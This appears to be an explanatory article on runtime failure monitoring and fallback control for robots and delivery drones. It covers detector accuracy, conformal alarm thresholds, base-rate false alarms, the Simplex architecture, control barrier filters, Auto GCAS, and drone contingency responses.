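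The team also tested a real two-armed robot on three tasks. The table gives balanced accuracy for each task and the time per check on a data-centre graphics processor. Where the monitor depends on the robot controller's output, that time includes the 67 milliseconds the controller takes.

| Monitor | Signal | Fold cloth | Stack plates | Pick cubes | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | Inconsistent actions | 0.613 | 0.721 | 0.546 | 224 |
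| LogpZO | Distance from successful runs | 0.650 | 0.893 | 0.632 | 77 |
| FIPER | Unfamiliar images, uncertain actions | 0.513 | 0.759 | 0.800 | 225 |
| SAFE-MLP | Controller's internal features | 0.688 | 0.892 | 0.681 | 67 |
| ReAP | Current and predicted risk | 0.713 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 81 |

ReAP's detector takes under 10 milliseconds when it runs alone, and the predictor adds about 14 milliseconds to the controller's time. That is fast enough for many physical systems, although a drone would carry a weaker processor. The accuracy figures are less reliable because each task had only 40 test runs. The plate-stacking robot fails about a quarter of the time, so its scores are based on roughly ten failures, and the gap between 0.900 and 0.893 is not meaningful in a sample that small. SAFE-MLP beat ReAP at folding cloth on the score that rewards early alarms. The researchers also recorded the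 alarms without letting them affect the robot, so the experiment did not test how many failures an alarm would have prevented.

Some drone failures, such as landing on a child, are too dangerous to collect as training examples. ReAP's developers could safely collect dozens of dropped plates. Simulation can supply some examples for drones, if the simulated failures resemble the real ones. ReAP also transfers poorly to new tasks. When the researchers held three of ten simulated tasks out of training and tested on those, balanced accuracy was 0.677, compared with 0.770 when they trained on all ten.

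### Choosing the alarm threshold

All these detectors produce a number, and somebody has to decide how high it may go before the alarm sounds. Conformal calibration sets that threshold from data and can guarantee a limit on false alarms. The engineer takes $n$ successful flights that played no part in training and records the highest risk score in each. For a permitted false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score in position

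$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

when the scores are in order from lowest to highest. With 99 flights and a permitted rate of 5 per cent, $k$ is 95, so the threshold is the 95th lowest score.

The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the next successful flight comes from the same conditions as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5 per cent. The guarantee holds even if the scores don't follow a bell curve and the model that produces them is poor.

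With $n$ successful flights, the lowest rate that can be guaranteed is $1/(n+1)$, so a 1 per cent limit needs at least 99 flights and a 0.1 per cent limit needs 999. For two of their real-robot tasks, Liu and colleagues had 20 successful runs for calibration, too few to guarantee a rate below 4.8 per cent. They used a simpler estimate of the threshold and state that it carries no such guarantee.

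The alarm threshold has to be calculated for the flight as a whole. If an engineer sets a separate threshold with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate for each of 100 moments in a flight, and the scores at those moments are independent, 99.4 per cent of successful flights will trigger at least one false alarm. Real scores vary together, so the true figure would be lower, but still far above 5 per cent. Running two monitors and accepting an alarm from either, as ReAP does, can also double the false-alarm rate, so limiting each monitor to 5 per cent guarantees only a 10 per cent limit for the pair.

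The argument about ranks requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration flights and the new flight could swap places without changing the probabilities. A first snowfall, a new camera or a software update breaks this assumption. Suppose the risk scores follow a bell curve and the threshold gives 1 per cent false alarms in summer. If winter raises every score by one standard deviation, false alarms rise to about 9 per cent. If a change lowers the scores instead, false alarms become rarer, but the monitor also misses more failures, and operators may notice only that there are fewer alarms.

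Fresh calibration flights can restore the false-alarm limit after a change, but not detection. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a threshold so high that no alarm ever sounds would satisfy it. In ReAP's test on unfamiliar tasks, the researchers set new thresholds using runs of those tasks, but accuracy was still lower because the risk scores no longer separated success from failure as well.

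### Why most alarms are false

A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent sounds low, but its effect depends on how often real failures happen. Suppose one flight in 1,000 involves a failure that the monitor is meant to detect, and the monitor detects 95 per cent of them. In 100,000 flights there are 100 failures, of which it detects 95. The other 99,900 flights produce 999 false alarms. The probability that any given alarm is real is therefore

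$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{95}{95 + 999} \approx 0.087$$

or about 9 per cent. Better detection hardly changes this, since even a monitor that caught all 100 failures would be right in only 9.1 per cent of its alarms. To make half of the alarms real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095 per cent, and a conformal guarantee at that level needs more than 1,000 calibration flights.

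The problem can be hard to see in published tests because the robots fail so often. At one threshold setting, Liu and colleagues counted ReAP's alarms in 150 simulated runs with each of two controllers, π0 and OpenVLA. The last column below is calculated with the same detection and false-alarm rates, but for a system that fails once in 1,000 runs.

| Monitor | Failures detected | False alarms in successful runs | Alarms that were real in the test | Alarms that would be real at 1 failure in 1,000 |
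|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP with π0 | 51 of 60 | 3 of 90 | 94% | 2.5% |
| ReAP with OpenVLA | 62 of 75 | 21 of 75 | 75% | 0.3% |

Three false alarms are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, and ReAP was not designed for drones. Still, when failures become rare, the same monitor's alarms go from nearly always right to nearly always wrong.

For a company making 100,000 flights a year, the example with 95 per cent detection means three alarms a day, with a real failure among them about every four days. An operator who dismissed every alarm would be right 91 per cent of the time, but would ignore all 95 failures that the monitor caught. People in that job would probably become slower to respond. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that human intervention gives limited protection when the warning comes late or the operator lacks the information, time or authority to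 act on it. A remote operator with two seconds to respond can do little with a risk score of 0.8 alone, but a camera image with the suspect area marked might support a quick decision.

An automatic fallback doesn't get tired of false alarms, but it carries out every one of them. If the response is an emergency landing, the company makes 1,094 emergency landings to deal with 95 failures. Let $h$ be the probability of injury when nobody responds to a failure, and $q$ the probability of injury in an emergency landing. Even if the landing always removes the original danger, it reduces injuries only when

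$$1094\,q < 95\,h$$

so the landing has to be less than about one-eleventh as dangerous as the failure. This favours a mild first response, such as stopping the descent and taking another look, with a forced landing held back for stronger evidence.

A second monitor can supply that evidence. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, it confirms about 90 of the 95 real alarms and only 10 of the 999 false ones, so 90 per cent of confirmed alarms are real. If a tenth of the false alarms have a cause that triggers both monitors, the second monitor confirms about 109 false alarms, and the share of confirmed alarms that are real drops to 45 per cent. As with sensor voting, the benefit depends on whether the two monitors fail for different reasons.

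### Building caution into the model

Most of the detectors described so far judge a situation from the latest image or planned action. A probabilistic monitor instead combines a series of noisy observations with a model of how the situation usually develops. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an autonomous plane approaching a runway while vehicles move on the ground. The plane's cameras give only approximate positions for the vehicles, and the monitor must estimate the probability that the plane will come too close to one of them within a set number of steps.

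Their method uses a hidden Markov model. This is a list of possible states, such as combinations of plane and vehicle positions, with a probability for each move from one state to another and for each observation that a state can produce. An ordinary model stores one number for each move. If a vehicle turned onto the runway in none of the few simulations that reached a certain position, the model may learn a probability of zero. The version that Skurka and colleagues use stores a range, which stays wide until the data narrow it. The monitor then reports the highest risk that any values within the ranges allow:

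$$M(\tau) = \max_{H} R_H(\tau)$$

where $\tau$ is the series of observations and $R_H(\tau)$ is the risk according to one possible model $H$. During training, the software looks for observation series on which the highest and lowest risks are far apart, and runs more simulations near those. On one test problem, this produced an equally good monitor from about two-thirds of the states that training without the targeted simulations had to explore.

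The researchers compared the results with those of an ideal monitor that knows the true probabilities but still makes mistakes because the observations are noisy. On the smaller problems, including a landing model with 1,170 states, the new monitor missed fewer dangerous cases than the ideal one at every alarm threshold, except in one case where the researchers had deliberately withheld some of the variables. Its false alarm rate stayed close to the ideal monitor's. On one problem with two moving robots, ordinary hidden Markov models underestimated the risk in almost half the cases. A regression model and a neural monitor with conformal calibration were both less accurate, although the researchers note that the neural method was meant for systems without random behaviour.

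The new monitor's caution makes it slower. On a larger version of the two-robot problem, it needed 20 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 1.8 for an ordinary hidden Markov model and 0.003 for regression. Large models are a more serious problem. The computation for a landing model with 21,520 states did not finish within 12 hours, and on one with 10,760 states every method's estimates were far from the ideal, possibly because dangerous outcomes were so rare in the simulations. The engineer also has to list the states in advance, which is feasible for positions on a runway but not for everything that might be lying on a lawn.

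### A large model as the monitor

A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, seems to avoid that last problem. Its training data covers far more of the world than any delivery company's flight recordings, so it may recognise a paddling pool or a sleeping dog that never appeared in the landing network's training data. An operator could simply ask it whether anybody is on the grass.

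Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested how reliably such models answer easy questions. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four near-identical versions, covering skills such as counting objects, reading a sign and following an arrow. The team put every question to 18 models six times. Besides the usual single-try accuracy, they calculated the probability that four tries out of the six would all be correct:

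$$\text{pass}^4 = \prod_{i=0}^{3} \frac{c-i}{6-i}$$

where $c$ is the number of correct answers. A model that is right five times out of six has a single-try accuracy of 83 per cent, but its chance of four correct answers in a row is only one in three. For the strictest score, a model has to answer all four versions of a question correctly on all four tries.

The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent on the strictest score. A monitor's task is closer to the strict test, because it answers much the same question repeatedly as a drone descends, and one wrong answer can make it miss a child or abort a delivery. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8 per cent on a single try and 92.4 per cent on the strict test.

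Repeating the question would not have solved the problem, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes. The probability of getting at least one of four tries right was 97.9 per cent, hardly more than for a single try. If the errors had been random, at least one of the four would almost always have been correct. Different models also failed on the same questions. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models, which came from three companies, got the same version wrong at least once, while the other three versions caused few errors. A vote among large models would therefore have the same weakness as an ensemble trained on shared data.

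Visual errors made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path, followed by miscounting objects, and partly hidden objects were a recurring cause. Checking a garden requires the same visual skills. Extra reasoning helped little on visual questions. Cutting the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low lowered its strict score by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but by only 3.1 points on visual ones.

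These rates probably overstate how often a model would err on ordinary pictures, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had already made at least one model fail. Many of the images were also AI-generated. Individual volunteers made mistakes too, getting 90.8 per cent of the original questions right, though nobody tested their consistency over repeated tries. Still, the results show that a model can be capable of hard mathematics and yet be unreliable at counting the people on a lawn.

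*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 detectors based on vision-language models on 2,197 attempts by robots to handle objects. The best reached a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77. A detector could get that score by catching 77 per cent of failures and raising false alarms on 23 per cent of successful attempts. If one flight in 1,000 failed, such a detector would raise about 300 false alarms for every real one. Models tuned to detect robot failures mostly did worse than general-purpose ones, so more training on robot data is not a reliable remedy.

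*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that 2024 models raised many false alarms when given a single image and far fewer when given video. The video monitor and STAC together detected every failure in a box-closing task, with a false-alarm rate of 13 per cent.

*Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, a survey by Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026), identifies judging whether a step has succeeded as the weakest point of systems in which a large model supervises a faster controller. Supervision can fail because the condition it checks does not cover the failure, because the check comes too late, or because no recovery remains by then. A better model helps mainly with the first problem. For the other two, the survey recommends checks that are fixed in advance, need little compute and run at the controller's speed. It reserves slower judgements for cases where the machine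 can tolerate the delay, as AESOP does by keeping a fallback available while a language model chooses. A drone can hover above a garden for a few seconds while a large model examines the lawn, but it cannot wait for the model after losing a propeller.

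## Handing control to a simpler backup

An alarm is useful only if something trustworthy can act on it. Run-time assurance pairs an unproven controller with a simple, well-tested backup, which takes over just before the machine reaches a state from which the backup could no longer rescue it. The switch depends on where the next command would lead, not on how confident the unproven controller is or whether the scene is new to it.

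### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the idea in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates the architecture, called Simplex, to about 1997. Simplex has four parts. An advanced controller does the job well, but nobody has proved it safe. A backup controller performs worse but is simple enough for engineers to verify. A monitor checks the machine's state and the advanced controller's proposed command, and a switch sends one controller's output to the motors.

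*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with two programs that sort a list: a fast one that is too complex to verify, and a slow bubble sort that has been proven correct. The fast program is allowed to rearrange the items but not alter them, and a short checker then tests whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program is late, the bubble sort does the work instead. The output is always correct, even if a person replaces the fast program.

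A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because banking left may be right or wrong for reasons that appear only later. Sha's solution is to check whether the backup could still recover from the state that the command would produce:

$$u_{\text{actual}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{adv}} & \text{if } F(x, u_{\text{adv}}) \in \mathcal{R} \\ u_{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

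Here $x$ is the current state, such as the drone's position and velocity, and $u_{\text{adv}}$ and $u_{\text{backup}}$ are the commands from the two controllers. $F(x, u)$ is the state one control step later, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of recoverable states, from which the backup can keep the machine safe indefinitely.

This rule keeps the drone safe as long as it starts in a recoverable state. If the switch accepts the advanced command, the next state is recoverable, because the switch accepts only commands that lead to recoverable states. If it rejects the command, the backup takes over from a recoverable state and, by the definition of $\mathcal{R}$, keeps the drone in that set. The drone is therefore recoverable at the next step in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to every step after that.

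This proof doesn't depend on the quality of the advanced controller, which could be a neural network or a human pilot. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers therefore don't have to repeat the safety verification whenever they change that controller. This is increasingly useful because companies replace general-purpose models every few months, and Dong and colleagues report that in 2026 such models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, began issuing low-level robot commands directly.

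The recoverable set is smaller than the set of states in which nothing bad has happened yet. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash.

The Boeing 777 uses the same principle. Its normal flight controller is complex and highly optimised, while its secondary controller is based on the simpler control laws of the older 747. According to Sha, the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

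### How close is too close

The MK30's top speed of 73 miles an hour is 32.6 metres per second. Suppose a drone is flying at that speed towards a crane, and its backup does nothing except brake to a hover. Assume that one second passes before the braking takes effect, and that the drone then slows by 5 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\,\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} = 32.6 \times 1 + \frac{32.6^2}{2 \times 5} \approx 139 \text{ metres}$$

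where $v$ is the speed, $\tau$ the delay and $b$ the braking rate. The delay and the braking rate are assumptions for the example, not Amazon's figures.

The switch has to act slightly before the drone is 139 metres from the crane, because the rule tests the next state. If the monitor runs ten times a second, the drone covers 3.3 metres between checks. At 145 metres, flying on would bring it to about 142 metres, so the switch accepts the command. At 141 metres the drone could still stop, but flying on would bring it to less than 138 metres, so the backup has to brake now. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common shortcut, which is to shrink the recoverable set by the furthest the state can move in one step and to switch when the machine leaves the smaller set.

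Every extra second of delay moves the boundary out by 32.6 metres, and weaker braking moves it too:

| Delay | Stopping distance, braking at 5 m/s² | Stopping distance, braking at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 110 m | 136 m |
| 0.5 s | 123 m | 149 m |
| 1 s | 139 m | 165 m |
| 2 s | 171 m | 198 m |

The calculation has to use the longest possible delay. If commands reach the drone over a radio link that usually takes a tenth of a second but occasionally takes two seconds, the switch must act at 171 metres every time. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes a variant called Net-Simplex that builds a network's maximum delay into the recoverable set, so it doesn't work if the delay has no maximum.

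The drone also has to detect the crane from far enough away. With a sensor range of 100 metres and a one-second delay, it could not safely fly faster than 27 metres per second, even in an empty sky.

One formula gives the whole recoverable set for braking in a straight line, but the set is harder to find for most machines. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two approaches. Engineers can calculate the set in advance, which leaves the onboard computer little to do but becomes intractable for complicated machines. Alternatively, the software can simulate the backup from the proposed next state and check that the machine reaches a condition already known to be safe, such as a hover. For a fixed-wing drone, which can't hover, the simulation could end in a circling pattern clear of obstacles. The longer the simulated manoeuvre, the more noise and model errors degrade the prediction.

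Simulating in flight also means that engineers need not verify the backup controller in advance, because the software checks each escape plan before relying on it. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses this approach. When the backup fails to produce a safe new plan, the machine follows the last plan that passed. The backup can therefore be a neural network, but safety then depends on the checker and the model it uses for its predictions.

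### Altering a command instead of replacing it

A switch is abrupt. In the crane example it leaves the drone at full speed until about 140 metres, then brakes as hard as possible. A safety filter instead changes the advanced command as little as it can:

$$u_{\text{actual}} = \arg\min_{u}\; \|u - u_{\text{adv}}\|^2$$

The filter searches only among commands that the machine can carry out and that meet a safety condition. The usual choice is the control barrier condition:

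$$\nabla h(x) \cdot \big(f(x) + g(x)\,u\big) \;\ge\; -\gamma\, h(x)$$

The function $h(x)$ measures the safety margin in state $x$. It is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The gradient $\nabla h(x)$ describes how the margin changes with each part of the state. $f(x)$ is how the state changes when the command is zero, and $g(x)\,u$ is the change that command $u$ adds. The left side is the rate at which the margin grows or shrinks under that command. The designer chooses the positive constant $\gamma$, which limits how fast the margin may shrink. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink, and at zero it may not shrink at all.

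For the drone and the crane, leave out the delay and let the margin be the distance to the crane minus the braking distance, $h = d - v^2/2b$. The command $u$ is the drone's acceleration. The condition then becomes

$$u \le b\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right)$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.5 per second, the filter lets the drone hold its full speed until it is 171 metres from the crane. If the drone were still at full speed at 150 metres, the filter would require it to slow by 1.6 metres per second every second. If it were still at full speed at 106 metres, the margin would be zero and the filter would require full braking. A switch would not intervene until that point. With $\gamma$ at 2 per second, the filter would start slowing the drone at about 123 metres, so a higher value means later and harsher braking.

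Filtering takes more computation, and finding a suitable $h$ is difficult. Full braking always satisfies the condition in this example, but many machines might have states in which no available command does. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) say that constructing valid barrier functions for nonlinear machines with limited controls is an open problem. They add that the protection can fail if the optimisation finishes late.

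Researchers also disagree about which method causes chattering, the rapid alternation between commands that wears out motors. Hobbs and colleagues attribute it to switches and present filters as the solution. Jäger and colleagues list it as a weakness of filters, because small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set can turn the constraint on and off. Both are probably right. A filter's output varies smoothly with the state, but sensor noise makes the estimated state fluctuate, and the output fluctuates with it.

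A third method averages the two controllers' commands and gives the backup more weight as danger approaches. This makes the handover smooth, but the method is hard to prove safe. If one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the averaged command sends the drone straight into the tree.

### A drone standard and a fighter-jet record

ASTM F3269 was ASTM International's first standard for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues say it is based on Simplex and describe it as a near-term way to certify controllers that engineers can't verify by traditional means. A second version also allows for filters.

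The standard's architecture allows several backups, for example one that avoids the ground, one that avoids other aircraft and one that keeps the drone out of forbidden airspace. Two dangers can then require different manoeuvres at the same time. One experimental design handles the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, so it might climb away from a hillside into forbidden airspace. A single backup that accounts for all the dangers together could find a better escape, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that it costs much more and takes longer to build.

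The best-documented use of run-time assurance is in fighter jets. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds while the instructor radioed the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled the jet out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

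In automatic ground collision avoidance, the human pilot is the unproven controller and the backup is a single manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. It also states that 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities come from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these. The 98 per cent is an estimate, so the saves are stronger evidence, but a list of saves omits any crashes that the system failed to prevent.

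The designers of an automatic ground-collision avoidance system for aircraft ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off, so it had to act later than an alert pilot would. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground from various angles and pulled up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers do not count an automatic pull-up as a nuisance if it begins when less than 1.5 seconds remain before a pull-up would scrape the ground.

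The US Air Force fielded the system on the F-35 in 2019, and other forces are still adopting it. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, and NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports the same plan for Israel's F-16s. Taiwan lost an F-16V at sea in January 2026 and then asked the US Air Force to speed up its version. *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, reports that Taiwan and the US have been testing new flight software since July.

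Auto GCAS avoids fixed terrain by comparing the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map. A delivery drone's task is harder in one respect, because it has to detect for itself obstacles that are often missing from maps, such as cranes, power lines and children.

### Keeping a way out while a slow model works

Some situations require more judgement than a fixed manoeuvre provides. If a drone finds people on its landing pad, it may have to choose between a nearby roof and a more distant pad. A language model could help with that choice, but it may take several seconds to answer, and by then the drone may be unable to reach the site the model picks.

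Sinha and colleagues addressed this problem with AESOP, a system described in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024). A fast detector compares the current observation with earlier ones, using numerical features that a language model computes from a description of the scene. If the observation looks unusual, a slower language model reasons about it and selects a fallback. Meanwhile, the planner restricts the robot to movements that keep every candidate fallback feasible for as long as the slower model might take to respond.

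Suppose the drone has enough battery for another 600 metres, with a roof 300 metres ahead and a spare pad 500 metres behind. If it continues forward at 10 metres per second, it loses 10 metres of range each second while the pad gets 10 metres further away, so after five seconds it can no longer reach the pad. If it turns back, it can still reach either place for 15 seconds. A planner of this kind would therefore turn back before the model had answered.

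The language model's answer can still be wrong. AESOP limits the damage by letting the model choose only among fallbacks the planner has already found feasible, so a poor choice might send the drone to the less convenient site but not to one beyond its range. The guarantee holds only if the fast detector notices the problem, the slow model answers within the assumed time, and the list of fallbacks includes a safe one.

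### Safe driving to the wrong place

A Simplex monitor that checks only for collisions will let a drone fly to the wrong house. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, extended the switching rule to cover the task as well as the vehicle. Before accepting a command, their monitor predicts several steps ahead to check that the car will avoid collisions and stay on the road, and that it can still pass its required checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and reach its goal on the remaining fuel budget. If any check fails, a fallback slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

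The researchers tested the monitor in a highway simulator by injecting faults into the planner's commands. The faults made the car skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted area, or waste so much of its budget that it could not finish. They began where they would do the most harm, such as just before a checkpoint. Some lasted until the end of the run, and others partly cleared up. The researchers ran each method 108 times, using the same traffic and faults for every method. The table gives averages, and the success rates are accurate to within about nine percentage points.

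| Method | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No run-time assurance | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Simplex, vehicle safety only | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Mission rules, current state only | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Vehicle and mission, several steps ahead | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

Simplex scored zero because the test gave its monitor no information about checkpoints or budgets. The result for the current-state monitor is more informative. It detected 41 per cent of the faults and triggered the fallback about 30 times a run, but the car completed no more missions than one without a monitor, because the monitor often intervened after the mission was already in trouble.

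Looking further ahead helped up to a point. The new monitor completed 52 per cent of missions with a one-step prediction, 72 per cent with four steps and 73 per cent with eight. Fallbacks also fell, from about 17 per run with one step to about 5 with four. The monitor also raised a learned controller's success rate from 28 to 75 per cent, in 36 runs per method.

The backup failed in most of the remaining unsuccessful runs. In all 30 that Tsai and Hariri examined, it had activated but could not save the mission. In 24 of them the car broke its basic safety limits, such as its distance from other vehicles, and dense traffic contributed to 21. Slowing down in lane does not always return a car to safety in traffic, and the researchers had no proof that it would. The monitor is therefore a useful heuristic but lacks the guarantee that Simplex offers.

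### When the backup has the same blind spot

The switching rule uses the estimated state, which can be wrong. Suppose the drone's range sensor reads 40 metres too far. The monitor switches to the backup when the crane appears to be 139 metres away, but the crane is really 99 metres away. The backup brakes as designed, but the drone still hits the crane at 20 metres per second.

A common weakness of backup controllers is that they can fail along with the main controller, because the two often use the same data. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes the standard Simplex arrangement for drones, in which both controllers receive the sensor readings. A backup that relied on the MK30's lidar would also have wrongly registered a landing at 66 metres over Pendleton. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex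 protects only against faults in the advanced controller, so the backup and the monitor must run correctly. If all three share a processor, a crash can stop them together. A power failure like the one in Skydio's X10 would do the same even if they had separate processors.

Sha therefore requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the backup, and that the backup can always use the processor in time. One way to do this is to build the backup into a separate chip, where an operating-system crash cannot affect it.

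Separate checks block Auto GCAS from manoeuvring the jet whenever a supporting part has a fault, because with a failed navigation unit the system might roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. The pilot then flies without automatic protection against hitting the ground, as pilots did before 2014. A delivery drone has no pilot aboard, so its last backup has to work with fewer sensors, perhaps by descending slowly using only a barometer and gyroscopes.

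### The price of caution

Simplex's proof applies to a mathematical model of the machine, and real machines behave differently. Jäger and colleagues measured the difference on a wheeled robot for city navigation. In a parcel-delivery scenario, the robot had to stay within one metre of its path along a pavement. For the backup, they used two settings of a simple path-following controller. The slower setting can recover from a wider range of positions but takes longer to return to the path.

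The team first ran 4,000 simulations with the same equations as the proof, reversing the advanced controller's steering for three seconds in each. A monitor that looked one step (0.05 seconds) ahead kept the robot within a metre every time. On the real robot, the same monitor let it stray as far as 11.4 metres, probably because the equations left out wheel slip and motor delays. The researchers then tried looking further ahead. The table combines their results on circular tracks for each setting alone and for both together.

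| Look-ahead | Largest deviation from the path | Times the backup took over | Times the robot left the one-metre limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.4 m | 48 | 27 |
| 0.25 s | 2.3 m | 58 | 36 |
| 0.5 s | 1.1 m | 129 | 3 |
| 0.75 s | 0.7 m | 70 | 0 |

At 0.75 seconds the robot was safe in every trial, but the backup took over earlier than necessary. The researchers chose this time by experiment, so no proof covers it, and wet pavement might require a longer time. They suggest including wheel slip and motor delays in the original calculation instead, which would restore the proof but make the recoverable set smaller.

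Engineers can recover some of the lost freedom by calculating the set more precisely. Jäger and colleagues computed separate sets for different curves in the path, which took about 100 minutes per controller setting on a laptop, and the robot combined the relevant ones as it drove. Each decision then took 0.03 milliseconds on average and at most 4. Using both backup settings also let the advanced controller keep control slightly longer. In simulation, the robot strayed 0.44 metres on average before the backup took over, compared with 0.39 to 0.41 with one setting.

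Finally, the team let a neural network drive a realistic urban route with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. Over three runs, the backup intervened about once per run, for a second or less, and the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. The result is encouraging, but three runs are too few to show how often the backup would fail.

### When to give control back

In the crane example, if braking takes effect after 0.3 seconds instead of the assumed one second, the drone has some distance to spare. By the time it has slowed to 22.8 metres per second, the crane is 75 metres away, which is also the full stopping distance with a one-second delay. The state is therefore just recoverable again. If the switch returns control at that moment and the advanced controller flies on, the next check fails and the backup brakes again. The two controllers could alternate several times a second all the way to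 the crane.

The standard way to stop the controllers from alternating is hysteresis, which means using a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. Suppose the switch returns control only when the stopping distance is at most half the distance to the crane. The alternation stops, but the drone loses three-quarters of its speed, slowing to about 8 metres per second, 29 metres from the crane, before the advanced controller regains control.

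Jäger and colleagues return control only when the robot is well inside a smaller region around its path. Varying the size of that region by up to a fifth made no systematic difference, probably because the two boundaries were already far apart. In one set of trials the backup still took over 28 times, although the researchers had injected at most ten faults, so some faults probably triggered it more than once.

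The right moment to return control also depends on why the backup took over. Auto GCAS hands the jet back as soon as its path clears the ground. Host, in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*, describes the system's control as temporary, which makes sense because a pilot who has blacked out usually wakes up. But a software bug doesn't go away by itself, so a drone that gets its faulty controller back will soon need rescuing again. Hobbs and colleagues describe systems that keep the backup in control until a person has reset the computer. For a delivery drone, a reasonable compromise would be to return control after the first intervention, which a gust might have caused, and to have the backup land the drone if it must intervene again on the same flight.

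## What a delivery drone does when something fails in flight

Landing is only one of the fallbacks open to a delivery drone, and usually not the first. Designers arrange the responses as a ladder. The upper rungs save the delivery, or at least the aircraft, but more of the drone has to be working for them to succeed. The details vary between companies, but a typical ladder looks like this:

| Response | Typical trigger | What must still work |
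|---|---|---|
| Continue with reduced capability | Loss of one part that has a spare | Lift, steering and navigation |
| Hold in the air | Brief loss of radio link, person below | Lift, position, some battery |
| Return to base | Lasting loss of link, low battery, bad weather | Several minutes of normal flight |
| Divert to another site | Base closed or out of reach | Navigation to the other site |
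| Land at once | Several failures, nearby obstacle or aircraft | Controlled descent, a way to find clear ground |
| Open a parachute | Loss of control | Enough height, the release mechanism |
| Terminate the flight | Drone about to leave its permitted area | Only the cut-off |

The free autopilot PX4 normally holds the drone in place for a few seconds after most failures so that a pilot can step in. If several failures call for different responses, it carries out the most drastic one.

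Which fallback a drone must use depends partly on its distance from base. *Estimated Noise Levels for Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone* (2025), a study the consultancy ESA prepared for US regulators, gives Amazon's MK30 a normal cruising speed of 58.3 knots (30 metres per second) and a range of 7.5 miles. At that speed, a drone at the edge of its range is 6.7 minutes from base. A headwind of 10 metres per second lengthens the return to ten minutes, so a battery level that would be enough in still air may be too low. The drone also can't return to base if a fault is likely to bring it down before it gets there.

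Amazon calls an immediate landing a "safe contingent landing". According to FLYING Magazine, unexpected weather, obstacles, air traffic or the simultaneous failure of several systems can trigger one. The MK30 drone switches from forward flight on its wings to vertical flight on its six propellers, and its perception system scans the surroundings for a clear spot. A recovery team then collects the drone.

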